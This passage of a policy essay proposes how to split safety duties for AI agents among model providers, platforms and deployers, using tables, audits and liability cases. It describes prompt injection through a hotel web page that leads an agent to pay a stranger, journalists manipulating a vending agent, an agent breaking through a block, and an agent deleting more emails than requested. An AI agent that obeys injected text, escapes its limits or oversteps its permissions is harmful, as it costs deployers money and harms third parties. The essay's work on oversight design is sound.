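These proposals differ most over careless deployers. If the retailer never checks its agent's rankings and older applicants lose out, CoSAI's framework would make the retailer accountable. Under Zhang and Xu's list, responsibility would fall on the agent's provider, if on anyone, because the retailer did nothing deliberate. Anthropic's post leaves the question open. CoSAI's main duty tables and the other two proposals leave out checks on whether a customer is honest.

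### A division by party and hazard

The three tables below are a synthesis. No law or published framework contains this exact division, though many of the entries have precedents in banking, export control or the AI Act. They use three levels of hazard:

- A use is ordinary if mistakes mostly cost money and somebody will notice and correct them.
- A use is consequential if it can seriously harm people who may not notice or be able to undo the harm.
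- A use is dangerous if it needs an ability that could help someone do grave damage to strangers.

The deployer states its purpose at the start, but the platform shouldn't rely on that statement alone. If an agent tries to reject a job applicant or scan somebody else's computer, the platform should apply the stricter duties whatever the deployer said. This rule would also cover an agent that takes on hiring on its own initiative.

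Every deployment would need these precautions:

| Duty | Model provider | Agent platform | Deployer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests whether the model respects limits and discloses known faults | Tests the model with its tools | Tries the agent on its own task | Each can find faults the others would miss |
| Default permissions | Trains the model to stop when it lacks permission | Sets low limits on spending, messages and deletion | Raises only the limits it needs | One safe default protects even careless customers |
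| Customer checks | Identifies the platforms it supplies | Confirms a contact and means of payment | Gives true details | Fuller checks would cost more than the harm they prevent |
| Statement of use | States what the model is unsuitable for | Asks what the agent is for | Answers, and reports changes | Only the deployer knows its purpose |
| Monitoring | Looks for faults that recur across platforms | Watches for agents exceeding their limits | Checks results | Each sees different evidence |
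| Human oversight | Trains the model to ask when unsure | Supplies approval and stop controls | Decides who approves what | The deployer manages the staff but needs working controls |
| Logging | Records which model version replied | Records instructions, actions and approvals | Keeps logging switched on | Actions pass through the platform's software |
| Incident reports | Warns platforms about model faults | Warns customers and the model provider | Tells the platform and anyone harmed | Whoever finds a fault often can't fix it |
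| Cutting off access | Withdraws a faulty model version | Pauses an agent that is causing harm | Stops its own agent | Each can stop the part it controls |

A deployer that runs its own agent software would take over the platform's duties, because it controls the same things.

Deployers have to do some testing themselves because an agent can work well in one place and badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Better tests by Anthropic might not have predicted what a group of journalists would persuade the agent to do.

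In its filing, Anthropic calls the harness the "natural home" for records of what an agent did, because every action passes through it. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, reports that two industry coalitions want logs to distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. Without that distinction, a deployer could blame the agent for following the deployer's instructions.

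For consequential uses, the model provider's only added duties would be to answer questions about known biases and investigate reported faults, since it usually can't see how the deployer makes its decisions.

| Duty | Agent platform adds | Deployer adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Lets the deployer run trial cases | Tests accuracy and fairness, and repeats the tests when the model changes | A fault may affect only some groups |
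| Default permissions | Blocks final decisions until a person approves them | Leaves the block in place | A wrong decision may be hard to reverse |
| Customer checks | Confirms that the organisation exists | Names a responsible manager | Victims need someone to complain to |
| Statement of use | Compares the statement with the agent's settings | Signs a specific statement | A change of use becomes easier to notice and prove |
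| Monitoring | Flags approvals that are too fast | Rechecks a random sample of decisions | Unfair decisions can look normal in a log |
| Human oversight | Shows reviewers the evidence behind each recommendation | Gives a trained person time and authority to disagree | Hurried reviewers tend to approve everything |
| Logging | Keeps records until the deadline for complaints | Keeps the documents behind each decision | People may complain months later |
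| Incident reports | Helps to trace the cause | Tells the regulator and the people affected | Victims may not know what happened |
| Cutting off access | Suspends the harmful use only | Stops, then reconsiders past decisions | The customer's other uses may be harmless |

People will probably take approval more seriously if it is required only for consequential decisions. Pik reports that developers approve 93% of the permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that nobody reads them, but Anthropic also warns of "consent fatigue" in its filing. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 comments sent to NIST and found that several companies wanted more oversight when the stakes were higher. One of them, Docusign, gave the example of an agent renewing a $1 million contract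 without anyone checking.

Dangerous uses would add a further set:

| Duty | Model provider adds | Agent platform adds | Deployer adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures dangerous abilities and attempts to escape limits before release | Hires outsiders to attack its controls | Rehearses on an isolated copy | The first failure could be a disaster |
| Default permissions | Withholds the ability from the general public | Keeps the tools off, then allows only approved targets | Lists its targets | A fixed block works even if a person or the model makes a mistake |
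| Customer checks | Verifies direct customers and audits platforms | Verifies identity, expertise and account security | Supplies independent evidence | Criminals have reason to lie |
| Statement of use | Publishes which uses it allows | Confirms consent with each target's owner | Obtains written consent for each target | The owner has the least reason to lie |
| Monitoring | Compares activity across platforms | Compares each action with the approved targets | Watches for stolen keys | A criminal may split the work |
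| Human oversight | Has staff on call for urgent warnings | Has staff on call who can stop any agent | Has an expert supervise each job | Damage can spread within minutes |
| Logging | Keeps enough data to connect related requests | Keeps logs that the deployer can't alter | Gives investigators its own records | A dishonest deployer may destroy evidence |
| Incident reports | Reports serious incidents to a public body | Does the same | Does the same, and warns the target's owner | Separate reports may concern one attacker |
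| Cutting off access | Suspends platforms whose controls fail | Suspends the customer first and hears an appeal afterwards | Removes staff who leave | Waiting could cost more than a mistaken suspension |

### Auditing a platform in place of its customers

Under this division, a model provider would audit a platform's controls, much as a correspondent bank examines the bank it serves, but it wouldn't normally vet the platform's customers.

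Suppose a platform has approved 5,000 security testers, and an auditor examines 200 of their files at random. If 5% of the approvals lacked proper evidence, the auditor would expect to find about ten and would almost certainly find at least one. If 1% lacked it, there would be about a 13% chance of finding none. The sample would therefore reveal general carelessness but could miss occasional mistakes. It would also miss customers who submitted convincing forgeries, so the auditor should apply under false names and count how often the platform approves the application. The auditor should also measure what share of agents' activity the platform monitors, in case it has gaps like TD Bank's.

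UK financial regulation offers a precedent for giving auditors the access they would need. Reed and colleagues explain that a financial firm must ensure that its outsourcing suppliers give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to their data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial customers. Model providers could similarly make audits a condition of supplying a platform.

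Zhang and Xu's discussion of who should certify agents also applies to these audits. A company knows its own systems best but may use safety as an excuse to exclude competitors, while a government department may be too slow. Zhang and Xu see advantages in independent auditors under public oversight. One such audit could satisfy every model provider that supplies the platform.

The model provider would still need to tell customers apart. The platform could attach a code to each deployer's requests without revealing the deployer's name, so that the provider could ask the platform about a suspicious deployer. A platform would also have to disclose any other platforms that resell its service. Until a platform passed an audit, the provider would vet customers for dangerous uses itself, as Anthropic does now.

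### Who has failed if harm follows?

The travel agency uses the agent in an ordinary way. The platform sets a low spending limit, the agency raises it to cover a busy day, and an employee checks the bookings each evening. Suppose the agent books 40 rooms twice because the platform's software resends any request that takes too long. The platform is at fault because it should have found this problem when it tested the model with its tools. The agency still owes its customers refunds, but it can try to recover the money from the platform. If the agency had also removed the spending limit and stopped checking bookings, it would share the blame.

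Suppose instead that text hidden in a hotel's web page causes the agent to send $5,000 to a stranger. The platform has failed if it let the payment through without approval. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that several companies want at least one fixed rule outside the model, and that two think tanks cited attacks that got past models' defences more than 90% of the time. The model provider has failed if it knew about an unusual weakness and didn't warn platforms, but not just because an attack succeeded against its model.

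The retailer's use is consequential. It has to declare that it uses the agent for hiring, test whether the agent marks down older applicants, and give a trained recruiter enough time to review the rankings. If the retailer declares the agent as an "office assistant" and then uses it to reject people, the retailer has failed, and so has the platform if its software let the agent reject them without a person's approval. If a manager approves 270 rejections in three minutes, the retailer has failed to oversee its agent, and the platform has failed if it didn't flag the rapid approvals. The model provider is at fault if its tests showed a bias against older applicants and it didn't disclose the results.

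The security-testing firm has the most to do. It proves its identity and expertise, lists the computers it will test and gets written consent from their owners. The platform confirms that consent using contact details it found independently, then blocks testing of any computer not on the list. It makes one confirmation call for each client rather than checking each command this way.

If the firm forges a letter of consent and the platform never calls the client, both have failed, though only the firm has committed a crime. If a corrupt employee of the client confirms the forgery, the platform has done its job. If a tester mistypes an address and the agent attacks a neighbouring business, the platform has failed, because its block should have stopped the attack. If the agent breaks through a well-built block, the model provider comes under scrutiny, because it should have tested for that behaviour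 and warned the platform. The provider has also failed if it kept supplying the platform after an audit showed that the platform never called clients.

Sometimes harm will occur even though everyone did what the tables require, and somebody will still have to bear the loss.

### Five objections

Small platforms would find some of these duties expensive. A $200,000 audit would cost a platform with $2 million in sales 10% of its revenue, but one with $1 billion in sales only 0.02%. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that only one commenter, a trade group for app developers, directly raised the danger of shutting out small firms. They also warn that a technical standard based on one company's design would give that company a lasting advantage. Rules should therefore specify results, such as "no payment above the limit without approval", and let companies choose their own designs.

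A small platform can meet most of the duties for ordinary uses with software settings that it builds once. It could also avoid the most expensive duties by not offering dangerous tools. Exempting small platforms from those duties would be a mistake, because dishonest customers would choose an exempt one. This part of the market would still probably end up with fewer, larger companies.

Platforms could meet these duties without watching everything their customers do. For ordinary uses, the platform's software only has to compare an agent's actions with its limits, so no one has to read a law firm's documents, for example. Employees would normally read content only after a specific warning about a dangerous use, and the law should set a deadline for deleting it. Platforms also wouldn't have to search for every kind of lawbreaking. Customers with dangerous tools would still lose some privacy,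 and no technical design completely avoids that.

a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* objects that people who can't get a model from an American company can easily find a powerful open one abroad. As with precursor chemicals, restrictions on dangerous abilities are worth keeping only while the free substitutes are clearly worse, and regulators should drop them after that. But the objection doesn't affect most of the tables. Spending limits and human review protect people from honest deployers' mistakes, and an honest travel agency is unlikely to run its own model just to escape a spending limit.

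If duties depend on what a company knows, companies may avoid learning about misuse. A model provider could stop keeping records and then claim that it never saw any. To prevent this, duties should depend on what a company would have known if it had carried out its required checks. If required logs are missing, a court could presume that they would have supported the victim's case, much as courts applying the EU's product liability rules presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence. A provider could still offer zero data retention, as long as someone other than the deployer kept reliable records of dangerous uses.

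The last objection is that a few model providers could have the power to decide which lawful businesses get the best tools, and a refused customer might never learn why. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* criticises today's trusted-access programmes for "opaque criteria" and for approvals that don't carry over from one company to another. It recommends that the government develop standard credentials, so that a security firm could prove its expertise once and use the result everywhere.

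Zhang and Xu suggest safeguards for agents shut out of websites, and the same safeguards would suit customers refused by a provider. They want refusals to rest on evidence, emergency suspensions to have time limits, and the excluded party to have a chance to fix the problem and appeal. A public list of dangerous uses would also help, because a company couldn't then present a commercial or political refusal as a safety duty. These measures wouldn't force any company to accept a customer it disliked, so refused customers would still depend on competition between providers to find one that would accept them.

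### Safe harbours, insurance and a public body

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it follows certain rules. California's proposed SB 813 would offer "liability shields in exchange for opt-in compliance", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. A complete shield would be risky, because a company would have no reason to take any precaution the rules didn't require.

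A narrower version would be better. If a platform made the required checks and a criminal still deceived it, regulators wouldn't fine it, but victims could claim compensation. This would reduce the pressure on platforms to turn away every doubtful customer. Something similar may develop without a new law. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat any NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and insurers to use it when they decide whom to cover.

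Insurance could compensate victims when a deployer can't pay, or when nobody was at fault. Zhang and Xu suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside for claims. In the earlier example, a small deployer has a half-percent yearly chance of causing a $100 million loss. If the law required it to carry $10 million of insurance, the insurer would pay out an average of $50,000 a year and charge somewhat more. If the platform were liable for the other $90 million, its average loss would be $450,000 a year, so it would have a strong reason to insist on the $50,000 isolated network that would prevent the loss.

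This would make dangerous uses more expensive, and some small firms would give them up. That may be the right result if their fees don't cover the harm they risk. But insurers would have little past data for setting prices, and one fault in a popular model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. Compulsory cover should therefore start with dangerous uses and have a cap.

A public body could connect different platforms' reports about the same customer, as FinCEN does for banks, and warn other companies. The customer would need a way to challenge a false report, or one company's mistake could shut the customer out everywhere. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) says companies are unsure how far they can cooperate on AI safety under competition law, and proposes an antitrust safe harbour. Reporting to a public body would reduce the need for competitors to exchange customers'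 names directly.

The body should ask only for reports of serious incidents and well-founded suspicions about dangerous uses, or it could receive millions of reports that nobody reads. It would also need a definition of an incident that includes harm done without an attack. Anthropic notes in its filing that American cybersecurity guidance focuses on attackers and on events that occur "without lawful authority". Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails from one person, and it deletes all of last month's emails and everything that person ever sent. The agent had permission to delete emails and nobody attacked it, so the loss might not count as an incident. A reporting form for agents should therefore start with what happened and who was harmed, whether or not anyone broke in.
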